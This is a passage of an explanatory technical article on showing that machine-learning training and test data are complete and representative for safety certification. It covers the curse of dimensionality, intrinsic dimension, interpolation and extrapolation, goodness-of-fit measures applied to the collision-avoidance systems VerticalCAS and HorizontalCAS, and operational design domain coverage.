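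Kaye and Dixon want tool developers to document the contexts in which people should and should not use a method, along with any validation results. They also describe a stricter approach to public purchasing in Chile, where the public body buying an AI system has to evaluate the fairness metrics as well as the system. The public body decides which metrics are appropriate, though it is supposed to work with the supplier. This prevents the supplier from picking a test that its product passes.

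### The case for specialised tools

Many engineers would accept a tool that works on only one type of data. Specialisation can make a tool stronger. Nnenum, for example, can prove properties of ACAS Xu because it doesn't have to handle speech or images. A team can combine several specialised tools to cover more types of data than any one tool could.

The MLEAP Consortium largely agrees. It recommends checking the data before and after training, because a trained model can reveal unanticipated problems. For robustness, it suggests using formal methods to examine stability under normal conditions, statistical methods to explore the edges of the ODD, and experts to construct especially dangerous scenarios. It also sees a place for more general commercial software, such as Saimple. Saimple's maker, Numalis, was one of the project's three partners, so this recommendation deserves some independent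 checking.

Combining tools works well when each has a known range and the ranges together cover the task. A developer of ACAS Xu can use one tool to look for missing combinations and another to prove properties of the networks. For transcription, the Consortium found few suitable methods to combine. It had no time to explore how the nine methods in its table might work together, so the benefits of particular combinations remain largely untested. It expects every new type of task to need its own set of tools and substantial expert analysis, and it considers the current patchwork of specialised methods incompatible with industrial requirements.

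Several tools can also miss the same gap in the data. The developers of the damage camera could use Cleanlab to look for wrong labels, entropy to measure the spread of pixel values, and sample similarity to compare the training and test images. Suppose neither set contains a photograph taken outdoors at night, and nobody has tagged the images by place and time. Even if the labels were all correct, the pixel values well spread and the two sets very similar, the developers would have no evidence about how the camera performs on a dark airfield.

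## Why do methods that work with a few variables fail with many?

In the MLEAP Consortium's ratings, the methods that count missing combinations stop at 50 dimensions, but the difficulties begin well below that and have several separate causes. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) traces the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to Richard Bellman, who used it in 1961 for dynamic programming, the technique behind lookup tables like those of ACAS X. The phrase now covers at least four effects, which grow at different speeds as the number of variables, d, rises:

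| Effect | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, with ten bins per variable | 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10^20 | 10^100 |
| Share of a unit cube within 0.05 of its surface | 19% | 41% | 65% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| Spread of squared distances between random points, relative to their average | 84% | 53% | 37% | 26% | 12% |
| Extra data needed to cut the squared error of a density estimate tenfold | 32 times | 178 times | 3,162 times | 1 million times | 10^26 times |

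The edge and distance figures assume independent variables that spread evenly over their ranges, which is rarely true of real data.

### More cells and more edges

With ten bins per variable, each new variable multiplies the number of cells by ten. Halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of cells by 32 with five variables and by 1,024 with ten.

Random data need far more points than there are cells, because many points land in cells that already contain one. If 100,000 points fall at random over 100,000 equally likely cells, about 63% of the cells receive at least one point. Covering every cell takes about 1.2 million points on average, and with ten variables it takes about 236 billion. Developers who use a simulator can avoid these repeats by choosing each test case, but they still need at least one test per cell.

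A larger share of a cube's volume also lies near its surface as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Cutting away everything within 0.05 of the surface of a cube with sides of length 1 leaves a smaller cube with sides of 0.9 and a volume of 0.9^d, so the share near the surface is 1 − 0.9^d. A random point is near the surface if even one of its coordinates is close to either end of its range, which is almost certain with 100 coordinates.

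For a developer, this makes it harder to separate normal conditions from edge cases. Suppose an ODD has 20 parameters, and a simulator picks test conditions evenly from their ranges. In 88% of the tests, at least one parameter lies in the lowest or highest 5% of its range. That figure drops to 18% if values cluster near the middle, so that each parameter has only a 1% chance of falling in those outer parts.

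### Distances become alike

Many tools rely on the distance between data points. Nearest-neighbour methods assess a new input using the closest examples in the data, clustering methods group points that lie close together, and outlier detectors flag points that lie far from the rest.

The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per variable. With many variables, the large and small terms average out. For d independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, each term has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The sum therefore has a mean of d/6 and a variance of 7d/180, so its standard deviation is about 1.18/√d of its mean. With 100 variables this is about 12%, so most pairs of points are about equally far apart.

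Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved a more general result. They kept the number of data points fixed and let d grow. Writing D for the distance from a query point to a random data point, they showed that

if Var(D) / E(D)² → 0, then D_max / D_min → 1

If distances vary less and less relative to their average as variables are added, the farthest data point ends up barely farther away than the nearest. The variables don't have to be independent, since the condition holds in one of the paper's examples where every variable correlates with all the others.

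In a simulation of a million data points, the farthest point from a query was about 10 million times as far away as the nearest when the data had one variable, but only four times as far with 20 variables. A second test used about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far from the query as the nearest one.

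When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which point is nearest. Clustering also becomes harder, because a cluster is recognisable only if its members are clearly closer to each other than to other points.

Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger objected in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases* that such pessimism rests on "over-restrictive assumptions", and built a search method that exploits the statistical structure of real data. Beyer and colleagues had already identified exceptions. If all the points lie on a line or a flat plane within a 100-dimensional space, distances behave as they would in one or two dimensions. Neighbours also remain meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one.

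Photographs from the damage camera may not always meet that last condition. A photograph of an ordinary dent may well fall inside a cluster of similar photographs, but one of a new type of damage may fall outside every cluster. Choosing the nearest cluster then has the same weakness as choosing the nearest point. A distance-based tool might still flag the photograph as unusual, but it would be a poor guide to what the photograph resembles.

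### Estimating a distribution takes too much data

To compare a dataset with a target distribution, a developer may want to estimate the dataset's density, meaning how closely packed the data are in each region. A histogram does this by counting points in bins, but the number of bins multiplies with each added variable. Kernel density estimation avoids fixed bins by placing a small smooth bump over each data point and adding up the bumps.

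The developer has to choose the width of the bumps, h. Wide bumps blur real detail, which adds a squared error proportional to h⁴ if the true density is reasonably smooth. Narrow bumps each overlap too few data points, which adds a random error proportional to 1/(nh^d), where n is the number of points. The best width balances the two:

h⁴ = 1/(nh^d), so h = n^(−1/(4+d)), and the squared error shrinks as n^(−4/(4+d))

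*Density Estimation*, a set of course notes from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a squared error that shrinks in proportion to n^(-4/(4+d)), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of variables. Cutting the squared error tenfold therefore takes 10^((4+d)/4) times as much data, which is about 32 times as much for d = 2 and a million times as much for d = 20. Cutting the error itself tenfold means cutting the squared error a hundredfold, which takes 1,000 times as much data for d = 2 and a trillion times as much for d = 20.

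The online statistics text *The curse of dimensionality* converts the rate into dataset sizes. If 100 points are enough for one variable, reaching the same accuracy takes 10,000 points with six variables and 63,096 with eight, ignoring differences in the constants. The same formula gives about 4 billion points for 20 variables.

These methods fail because, with many variables, a neighbourhood large enough to contain useful data is no longer local. If the data are evenly spread, a cube containing 1% of the points spans 10% of each variable's range when there are 2 variables, but 79% when there are 20. An estimate for light rain at dusk would then draw on data from heavy rain at noon.

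A better estimator can't solve this problem in general, because a theorem in the Carnegie Mellon notes shows that none can beat this rate for the hardest densities of the same smoothness. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) shows that estimates keep improving only if d grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of n. Going from a thousand data points to a million doubles the logarithm, which allows roughly twice as many variables.

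A real distribution may be much easier to estimate than the worst case. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) cautions that worst-case results don't show how often a method does better, although it adds that kernel density estimation is slow for almost any density. The developer can get a faster rate by assuming more about the distribution. Chen (2025), in lecture notes also called *Density Estimation*, points out that the squared error shrinks as 1/n if the general form of the distribution is known, such as a bell curve with an unknown centre and width. If 20 variables are independent, the developer can estimate 20 separate one-variable distributions, and a tenfold cut in each squared error takes only 18 times as much data. Both shortcuts replace data with an assumption that the developer has to justify, and independence would be a false assumption for variables such as rain and poor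 visibility.

### Why neural networks can still learn from images

Neural networks classify images with 150,528 values well after training on about a million of them, even though the figures above seem to imply that no method could learn to do so from examples.

The usual explanation is the manifold hypothesis, the idea that data such as images lie on unknown low-dimensional surfaces, or manifolds, inside the space of all possible inputs (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025, *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*). Random pixel values almost never form a picture of anything, so real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space and vary in relatively few directions.

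Pope and colleagues based their estimates of intrinsic dimension on distances between neighbours. On a surface with m dimensions, the number of data points within a radius r grows roughly as r^m. Finding twice as many neighbours therefore means going about 41% farther if m = 2, but under 3% farther if m = 26. For each point x, the estimate is

m(x) = 1 / average of log(T_k / T_j), for j = 1 to k − 1

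where T_j is the distance to the jth nearest neighbour. The researchers then combined the estimates over many points. They tried several values of k, from 3 to 20, which is why their results are ranges:

| Dataset | Values per image | Intrinsic dimension | Cells at the lowest estimate, with ten bins | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 10^7 | 60,000 |
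| CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 10^13 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 | 10^26 | about 1.3 million |

To check the method, they used an image generator controlled by 128 numbers and fixed all but ten of them. The estimate was around ten, as it should be. They also trained classifiers on generated images. When they raised the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 and kept the image size the same, the classifiers needed more examples to reach a given accuracy. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the intrinsic dimension unchanged, had little effect on the number of examples needed. This is good evidence that the number of pixels is not what makes learning difficult.

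Low intrinsic dimension helps much less with coverage than with learning. Even 26 directions with ten bins each leave 10^26 cells. With only two bins each, there would still be 67 million cells, or about 50 for every ImageNet training image. Classifiers can nevertheless be accurate when the training data cover few of the cells. By 2021 the best MNIST classifiers had reached 99.84% accuracy, although the dataset's 60,000 training images could occupy at most 0.6% of 10 million cells.

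A classifier can do well without covering the cells because neighbouring cells often have the same right answer and the test images resemble the training images. Accuracy also gives rare conditions little weight. If lightning damage appears in 1% of photographs, a camera that misses all of it can still meet a 95% accuracy target. Demonstrating coverage also requires evidence for the rare conditions, which a high average accuracy doesn't provide.

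Estimates of intrinsic dimension are also in dispute. Huang, Chen and Chung note in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) that distance-based methods tend to underestimate it. For two ImageNet classes, koalas and butterflies, their estimates ranged from about 21 to 59 depending on the method. Adjusting the contrast of the koala pictures raised one estimate from 25 to 72.

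Some newer methods estimate intrinsic dimension using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Near a real image, the model's corrections push a noisy picture back towards the surface of realistic images, so researchers can estimate the surface's dimension by counting the directions the corrections don't affect. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites values of 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the earlier MNIST estimates as severe underestimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also found large differences between classes in the same dataset, so a single figure may not represent every class.

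Intrinsic dimension is also hard to measure in learned representations, where common estimators don't track the true value (Schulte, 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*). It seems safe to conclude that images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but not to base a safety argument on the estimate of 26. If the higher estimates are right, there are even more cells to cover.

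### Do models interpolate or extrapolate?

Engineers often trust a model more when it interpolates (works between known examples) than when it extrapolates (works beyond them). *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that models almost never interpolate in more than about 100 dimensions.

They defined interpolation by the convex hull of the training data. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A model interpolates if a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolates if it falls outside. For N points spread evenly through a ball, a theorem from 1988 puts the threshold at

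N = 2^(d/2) / d

As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if N is above this threshold, and outside if N is below it. The result is exact only in the limit, but as a rough guide, the threshold is about 51 points for d = 20 and 11 trillion for d = 100.

Even when data has low intrinsic dimension, new points can fall outside the region enclosed by the existing ones. A circle has only one intrinsic dimension, but a new point on it always lies outside the polygon that joins the existing points. Balestriero and colleagues found the same for a curve winding through many dimensions. How likely a new point is to fall outside depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

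They also tested learned representations from a network that turns each image into 512 numbers. When they picked ten of those numbers at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They concluded that falling outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will be right, since such networks perform well anyway.

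Their critics mostly accept the geometry but think the hull is the wrong test. On the circle, a new point between two close neighbours is only slightly outside the hull, and nobody would consider its value hard to predict. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reported that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the training hull, but "not too far outside". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet to define interpolation along the manifold instead, which on the circle would mean moving along the arc between known points. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation by the hull definition and close to interpolation by Chollet's.

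In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) tested the objection on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He took the 128-unit last internal layer of several small networks and trained a second network to compress its activity into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct it. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the original accuracy. In these compressed spaces, nearly all test images fell inside the training hull. With 16 numbers, about half did.

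The hull result is weaker than it looks, because compressing images makes them more likely to fall inside the hull. When Balestriero and colleagues kept only ten dimensions, between 81% and 95% of test images fell inside it, even with random projections or an untrained network. Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that, in the 16-number space, distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the network would be right better than hull membership did. The network was more likely to be wrong on images inside the hull but far from any example, and was usually right on images just outside it but close to an example. His experiments covered only small networks and test images from the same source as the training images, so they don't show how well distance would predict errors for a camera on an unfamiliar airfield.

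The dispute matters when setting a limit on where a model may operate. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that the hull may be too conservative a limit for high-dimensional data and describes an enlarged version. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) proposes a graded measure of how far an input lies from the known data, instead of a yes-or-no test. For the damage camera, a strict hull test on pixels would reject almost every new photograph. With few variables, the test can be too lenient. If a dataset has encounters below 1,000 feet and above 3,000 feet but none in between, an encounter at 2,000 feet is inside the hull even though it falls in a gap in the data.

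### Which limits hold in practice

The edge effect depends on how the variables are distributed, and it mostly disappears when a few underlying causes move them all together. Beyer and colleagues showed that distances can stay similar even when variables are correlated. Distances become informative again when the data have few underlying directions or form tight clusters. The density estimation theorem applies to the hardest case, and the convex hull threshold applies to points spread evenly through a ball. A developer who can show that the data have a simpler structure may need far less data than these results suggest.

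The number of cells is harder to reduce, because it depends on what the developer has set out to cover. A less demanding goal takes fewer tests. Covering all pairs of parameters takes far fewer than covering every combination, and if the goal is to estimate an average over random tests, the sampling error doesn't grow with dimension.

Dependencies between parameters also help if they rule out combinations. Suppose ten parameters have ten bins each, but the value of each parameter leaves only three possible bins for the next. The number of cells falls from 10 billion to 10 × 3⁹ = 196,830, which a simulator could cover. The developer then has to show that the excluded combinations can't occur. That is easy for snow at 25°C, but much harder for two aircraft in a position that air traffic rules forbid.

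## How can a dataset be shown to be representative?

Representativeness seems easier to demonstrate than completeness, because a dataset can have roughly the right proportions without a data point in every cell. A random sample of the photographs a camera will take in future use would match that use on every parameter, even those nobody had listed, apart from chance differences. But developers can't sample the future, and few datasets are random samples of the past. Developers therefore have to decide what kind of match they need, then compare their data with a target distribution.

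### Three meanings of "representative"

In 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six uses of "representative sample", one of which was praise for the data with no reasons given. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) proposes three measurable concepts. A "reflection" is a miniature of the population, with the same proportions. "Coverage" means that the sample includes the population's variety, whatever the proportions. "Representatives" are typical cases that each stand for a group, such as one average dent chosen to illustrate all dents. EASA's definition of representativeness matches reflection, while coverage is closer to completeness.

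When researchers call a dataset they publish representative, they usually mean that it is varied. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. At NeurIPS, 61% of the papers appealed to coverage and 14% to the idea of a miniature. At ICCV, a computer vision conference, the figures were 84% and 31%. Some papers used both ideas, and between 6% and 9% called their data representative without giving a reason.

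Over-sampling rare cases improves coverage, but the dataset then no longer has the same proportions as the population. If 4% of driving happens in snow and a model needs 400 snowy photographs, a dataset that kept the true proportions would need 10,000 photographs in total.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured this conflict on US census records from California. They trained linear models to predict income from nine characteristics, using samples of 31,306 records. The first sample kept the population's proportions of age, sex and race, and the second favoured people who were unlike most others. The second model's squared error on Californians was about 5% higher, but its predictions for White and Native American people differed less on one measure (0.16 instead of 0.24). It also did better in 41 of the 50 other places (49 states and Puerto Rico), where the mix of people differed from California's.

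The increase in error depends on how developers choose the extra cases. A third sample, drawn with a method that favours sets of dissimilar records, raised the error by only about 1%, but it also reduced the difference in predictions much less.

One option is to over-sample rare cases in the training data but keep them in their real proportions in the test data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) discusses requiring only the test data to be representative, and reports that its working group of aviation, rail and car engineers disagreed about this. Under that rule, developers might discover weak training data late, and they would lose one level of verification.

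Another way is to over-sample rare conditions in the test data too, then weight the results. Suppose a driving system makes errors on 1% of dry-road photographs, 2% in rain, 5% in fog and 10% in snow. With 500 photographs of each, the plain average is 4.5%. Weighting each rate by the expected 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% of driving gives 1.8%, and the estimate for snow rests on 500 photographs instead of the 80 or so in a proportional sample of the same total size. Weighting requires some data from every condition, and the result depends directly on the target distribution.

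### Why a standard test rejects large datasets

For a single parameter with a known target, statisticians use goodness-of-fit tests. EASA names the chi-squared test among its suggested methods. The developer divides the parameter into bins and compares the number of data points in each bin, O, with the number the target predicts, which is the sample size n times the bin's expected share p:

χ² = Σ (O − np)² / np

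If the data came from the target, the total for a four-bin parameter such as weather would exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time. By convention, the developer rejects a dataset whose total is above this value.

Suppose a dataset has 70.2% dry roads, 19.9% rain, 5.9% fog and 4% snow, which is almost exactly the target. It passes easily with 10,000 photographs (χ² = 0.27) but fails with 1.97 million in the same percentages (χ² = 54), because χ² grows in proportion to sample size when the percentages are fixed. Real data never match a target perfectly, so a large enough dataset will fail even if its differences from the target are unimportant.

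Small datasets have the opposite problem. A set of 200 photographs with 148 of dry roads, 40 of rain, 8 of fog and 4 of snow has half as many snow photographs as it should, but it passes the test with a χ² of 3.8. A pass may only mean that the developers have too little data to detect a mismatch.

These tests had already caused difficulties in EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, an April 2023 EASA report on mathematical proof methods for machine learning. Stefani and colleagues describe its experiment with a system that predicts the remaining useful life of equipment. The project team compared the durations of flight phases with bell-shaped targets from the ODD. Besides chi-squared, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves; the Lilliefors test, a variant for targets whose average and spread come from the data; and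 the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to extreme values. They found that a test could reject data that looked like a good match on a graph. Changing the significance level (the 5% above) could reverse the result, but they would have to justify the new level. Bins with few or no expected data points also made the results less reliable.

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried the chi-squared test on 1.97 million rows of simulated data for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The test rejected every parameter, including the time until the two aircraft are closest, which followed its target almost exactly.

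The size of the dataset explains much of this, but the chi-squared test also assumes independent observations, and these rows are not independent. They are successive records of the same simulated encounters, and two rows recorded moments apart in one encounter are nearly identical. The dataset therefore contains far fewer than 1.97 million independent observations, so the test overstates the evidence against the target.

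### Measuring the size of a mismatch

Stefani and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with two measures of how far the data are from the target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares each bin's target share P with its observed share Q:

KL = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

It is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when the data lack something the target contains. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the researchers gave every empty bin a share of one in a million. They rated values below 0.05 "Excellent", below 0.15 "Good", below 0.30 "Moderate", below 0.50 "Poor", and 0.50 or above "Fail".

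Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size from chi-squared:

V = √(χ² / n)

Its thresholds for the same ratings are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The researchers present both sets of thresholds as guidance.

The earlier dataset of 730 dry, 208 rainy, 62 foggy and no snowy photographs has a V of 0.20, rated "Moderate", and a KL divergence of 0.38, rated "Poor". Nearly all of the divergence comes from the missing snow. The KL rating also depends on the share given to the empty bin. A share of one in ten thousand would give a divergence of 0.20, rated "Moderate", while one in a billion would give 0.66, rated "Fail". Stefani and colleagues recognise this problem, so they fix one value for all parameters and document it.

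Their results for the two collision-avoidance systems were:

| Parameter | Target shape | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS: relative altitude | Bell curve | 89.65% | 1.04 (Fail) | 0.17 (Good) |
| VerticalCAS: own vertical rate | Bell curve | 64.35% | 1.55 (Fail) | 0.24 (Moderate) |
| VerticalCAS: time to closest approach | Even | 100% | 0.0002 (Excellent) | 0.0013 (Excellent) |
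| HorizontalCAS: distance to intruder | Even | 100% | 0.024 (Excellent) | 0.021 (Excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: direction of intruder | Even | 99.41% | 1.12 (Fail) | 0.28 (Moderate) |
| HorizontalCAS: relative heading | Even | 95.29% | 1.16 (Fail) | 0.56 (Fail) |
| HorizontalCAS: intruder speed | Even | 100% | 0.044 (Excellent) | 0.020 (Excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: time to closest approach | Even | 100% | 0.0019 (Excellent) | 0.0060 (Excellent) |

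Relative altitude has data in nearly 90% of its bins but still fails on KL divergence, because most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero while the target distribution spreads across 2,800 feet in each direction.

The "Good" rating for the same parameter is doubtful. Stefani and colleagues give the formula above, but most of their reported values of V fit a version that also divides χ² by the number of bins minus one. With 100 bins, this extra division makes V about ten times smaller. For example, KL divergence is about half of χ²/n when the mismatch is small, so the KL divergence of 0.0019 for HorizontalCAS's time to closest approach implies a V of about 0.06, ten times the reported figure. Under the printed formula, relative altitude would score about 1.67 and fail on both measures, and distance to the intruder would drop from "Excellent" to "Moderate". The thresholds come from the psychologist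 Jacob Cohen's conventions for the printed formula, so they are far too lenient for the smaller values.

Relative altitude fails the study's overall criterion in any case. The criterion requires a parameter to have data in every bin before either measure counts, and then to rate well on both. Four of the eight parameters meet it with the reported values. Two of the four are times to closest approach. These pass almost automatically because the simulator records at a fixed rate as the aircraft approach each other, so every second contributes about the same number of rows.

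### Where the target comes from

Comparing a dataset with a target is only as good as the target itself. Stefani and colleagues recommend deriving the target from the first of these sources that is available: real-world data, reference simulations, a physical or statistical assumption, or expert knowledge or industry standards. If none is available, the developer flags the parameter as undefined. In each case the developer records the source and the reasoning.

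They used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions for their own study because real data would have taken too long to obtain. For instance, they chose a bell curve for the aircraft's vertical rate because aircraft mostly climb and descend steadily, and rarely at extreme rates.

That makes the failures hard to interpret. The simulations covered near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are naturally at similar altitudes. Stefani and colleagues accept that the failures for altitude and vertical rate partly reflect targets that were too broad. A developer could make the altitude data pass by choosing a narrower bell curve, without adding any encounters. As with bin widths, the safeguard is to set and justify the target before looking at the data.

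Driving has more public statistics. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Hiller and colleagues, who compared recorded driving with OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. But separate sources mostly give proportions for each condition separately. A weather service can supply the share of hours with rain and a traffic counter the number of cars on a road, but developers need to know how much driving takes place on that road in the rain.

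### Matching each parameter but missing the combinations

The DLR comparison has the same limitation because it covers each parameter separately and leaves out the joint distribution. Suppose two parameters have ten bins each, and every data point falls in the same-numbered bin on both. Each parameter can have exactly 10% of the data in every bin, and so score zero on KL divergence and Cramér's V, while the data occupy only 10 of the 100 cells. With d such parameters, the data occupy 10 of 10^d cells, which is 10 of 10 billion for ten parameters.

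A less artificial dataset could have the right share of encounters at similar altitudes and the right share with under ten seconds to closest approach, but none with both. It would pass a separate check on each property while missing the most urgent encounters.

Checking pairs of parameters would reveal this gap, but combinations of three or more parameters can still be missing. For example, suppose three parameters each have bins numbered 0 to 9, and the third bin number is always the last digit of the sum of the other two. If the first two parameters are independent and each is spread evenly over its bins, every pair of parameters is spread evenly over its 100 combinations, but the data fill only 100 of the 1,000 three-way combinations.

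Some measures compare whole joint distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, which treats two distributions as piles of earth and measures the work needed to turn one into the other. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that such comparisons require a lot of computation for large, high-dimensional samples. Limited data is also an obstacle. When Yang and colleagues tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet, they could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few images in each group. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that guaranteeing representativeness is practically impossible with many interacting attributes.

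It is much easier to show that a dataset is unrepresentative than to show that it is representative, since one clear mismatch is enough. Delseny and colleagues similarly say that checking a sampling plan for human, systematic and random errors can show that the plan is bad, but doesn't necessarily validate it. A developer can still build a reasonable case by looking for mismatches where they would matter most and showing that there are none.

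### A range instead of a single score

The comparisons so far treat the target as known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, assume that developers have to estimate it from limited observations, and report a range of possible distances between the dataset and real use. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data, and updates it with what the developers observe. They call the method "imprecise" because it uses a set of priors instead of just one.

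They illustrate the idea with a coin that lands on heads 5 times in 12 tosses. A prior works like a number of imaginary tosses added to the real ones. With three imaginary heads and three imaginary tails, the estimated chance of heads is (5 + 3) / (12 + 6) = 0.44. If the analyst is willing to accept anything from two to four of each, the estimate ranges from

(5 + 2) / (12 + 2 + 4) = 0.39 to (5 + 4) / (12 + 4 + 2) = 0.50

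The paper gives 0.48 as the upper end, which doesn't follow from its own numbers.

For driving, the same calculation estimates how often each combination of conditions occurs:

estimated share = (m · prior share + observed count) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of real observations and m is the number of imaginary ones, which is larger when the analyst is more confident in the prior. The researchers then calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the dataset's shares and the estimated shares. It equals the fraction of the dataset that would have to move to other combinations to match the estimated shares.

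In the researchers' driving example, weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed each have two values, which gives 32 combinations. They compare all 32, so the method would catch gaps that checking each parameter separately would miss. The dataset contains 1,600 test scenarios, with difficult conditions such as bad weather and city streets at night deliberately over-represented. With m between 5 and 20, the distance ranges from 0.0011 to 0.0045, and the researchers conclude that the dataset is highly representative.

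That conclusion appears to be built into the example. The scenarios differ from the prior by about 0.11 under the paper's probabilities and sampling weights, so roughly 11% of them would have to move to match it. The reported distance is much smaller because the calculation seems to use the dataset's own 1,600 counts as the observations of real driving. The prior's weight is then at most 20 / 1,620, or about 1%, and the rest of the estimate comes from the dataset itself. The reported distances also grow in proportion to this weight, as they would if the two sets of counts were the same. The example shows how the arithmetic works, but it isn't evidence that the method can detect over-sampling. A real application would need separate observations from the road.

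The range also understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only the choice of prior. For the coin, the prior with three imaginary heads and three imaginary tails gives a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.67 once chance variation in the tosses is included, far wider than the range of 0.39 to 0.50.

The prior matters more as the number of parameters grows. With ten parameters of ten bins each, even a million real observations would leave at least 99.99% of the combinations empty, so their estimated shares would come entirely from the prior. The researchers therefore propose modeling only the dependencies that matter. In the driving example, they assume that road type affects weather and speed and that time of day affects traffic, which reduces the number of probabilities the analyst has to specify from 31 to 8. Because an overlooked dependency would distort the target, they recommend testing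 how much the result changes under different assumptions.

### Public driving datasets and missing crashes

Few public driving datasets come with evidence of this kind. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) assessed the documentation of well-known datasets and simulators against the safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800. For representativeness, they looked for an analysis of how the data's distribution differs from the intended ODD. KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X were all rated "partial", as were the simulators CARLA and LGSVL, and none received "explicit". The four datasets did much better on traceability and procedures for checking results.

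These ratings concern the documentation, so the data could be better than the ratings suggest. Researchers released the datasets mainly to compare algorithms, without a particular vehicle's ODD in mind. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes come from Boston and Singapore, and might suit a taxi service in Boston but not a lorry in rural Norway. A manufacturer that uses such a dataset has to define the target itself and compare the data with it.

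Comparing training data with test data doesn't show that a dataset is representative. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets, where the same locations appeared in both the training and test data. When the researchers separated the locations, mapping systems performed significantly worse. Training and test data can resemble each other closely because they show the same streets, but that isn't evidence that they resemble the roads where a car will drive.

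Some of the most important data may never reach any dataset. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. One, who managed a product that analyses data from vehicle fleets, said the most severe crashes destroy the equipment meant to record them. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most serious 10%, which the interviewee said account for 95% of fatal accidents.

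Those percentages come from one person's account, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Collecting data from more cars would add more minor crashes and leave the same gap. If the developers also derived their target distribution from the recorders, chi-squared, KL divergence and Cramér's V could all indicate a close match. Police or hospital records could reveal the gap because they don't depend on equipment in the car, but they couldn't replace the lost sensor recordings.

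## How can coverage of an operational design domain be shown?

A dataset can match its target on every parameter and still leave most cells of the operational design domain (ODD) empty, so developers also need to check completeness. EASA suggests that test data cover the whole ODD but leaves the method open. In April 2026, Stefani and colleagues at DLR published a method based on a strict reading of that suggestion. Developers first remove combinations of conditions that can't happen or don't affect safety, and then need at least one test in every remaining cell. The researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS.

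### Five steps on VerticalCAS

Developers first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, so that there are fewer to combine. They then have to check that the merged parameter doesn't hide a dangerous difference, for instance by temporarily dividing it more finely and looking for new failures. VerticalCAS has only five parameters, so the researchers skipped this step.

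Next, developers look at how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow exactly from physics. Developers have to estimate others from data, such as the link between rain and visibility. The VerticalCAS example uses two physical dependencies. A large altitude gap is harmless when little time remains to close it, and an aircraft that climbs or descends gets closer to the intruder only if the intruder is in that direction.

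The third step turns these dependencies into rules for removing cells. Suppose the intruder flies level and the system's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. The largest altitude gap that can still end in a near mid-air collision is then

h_max = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

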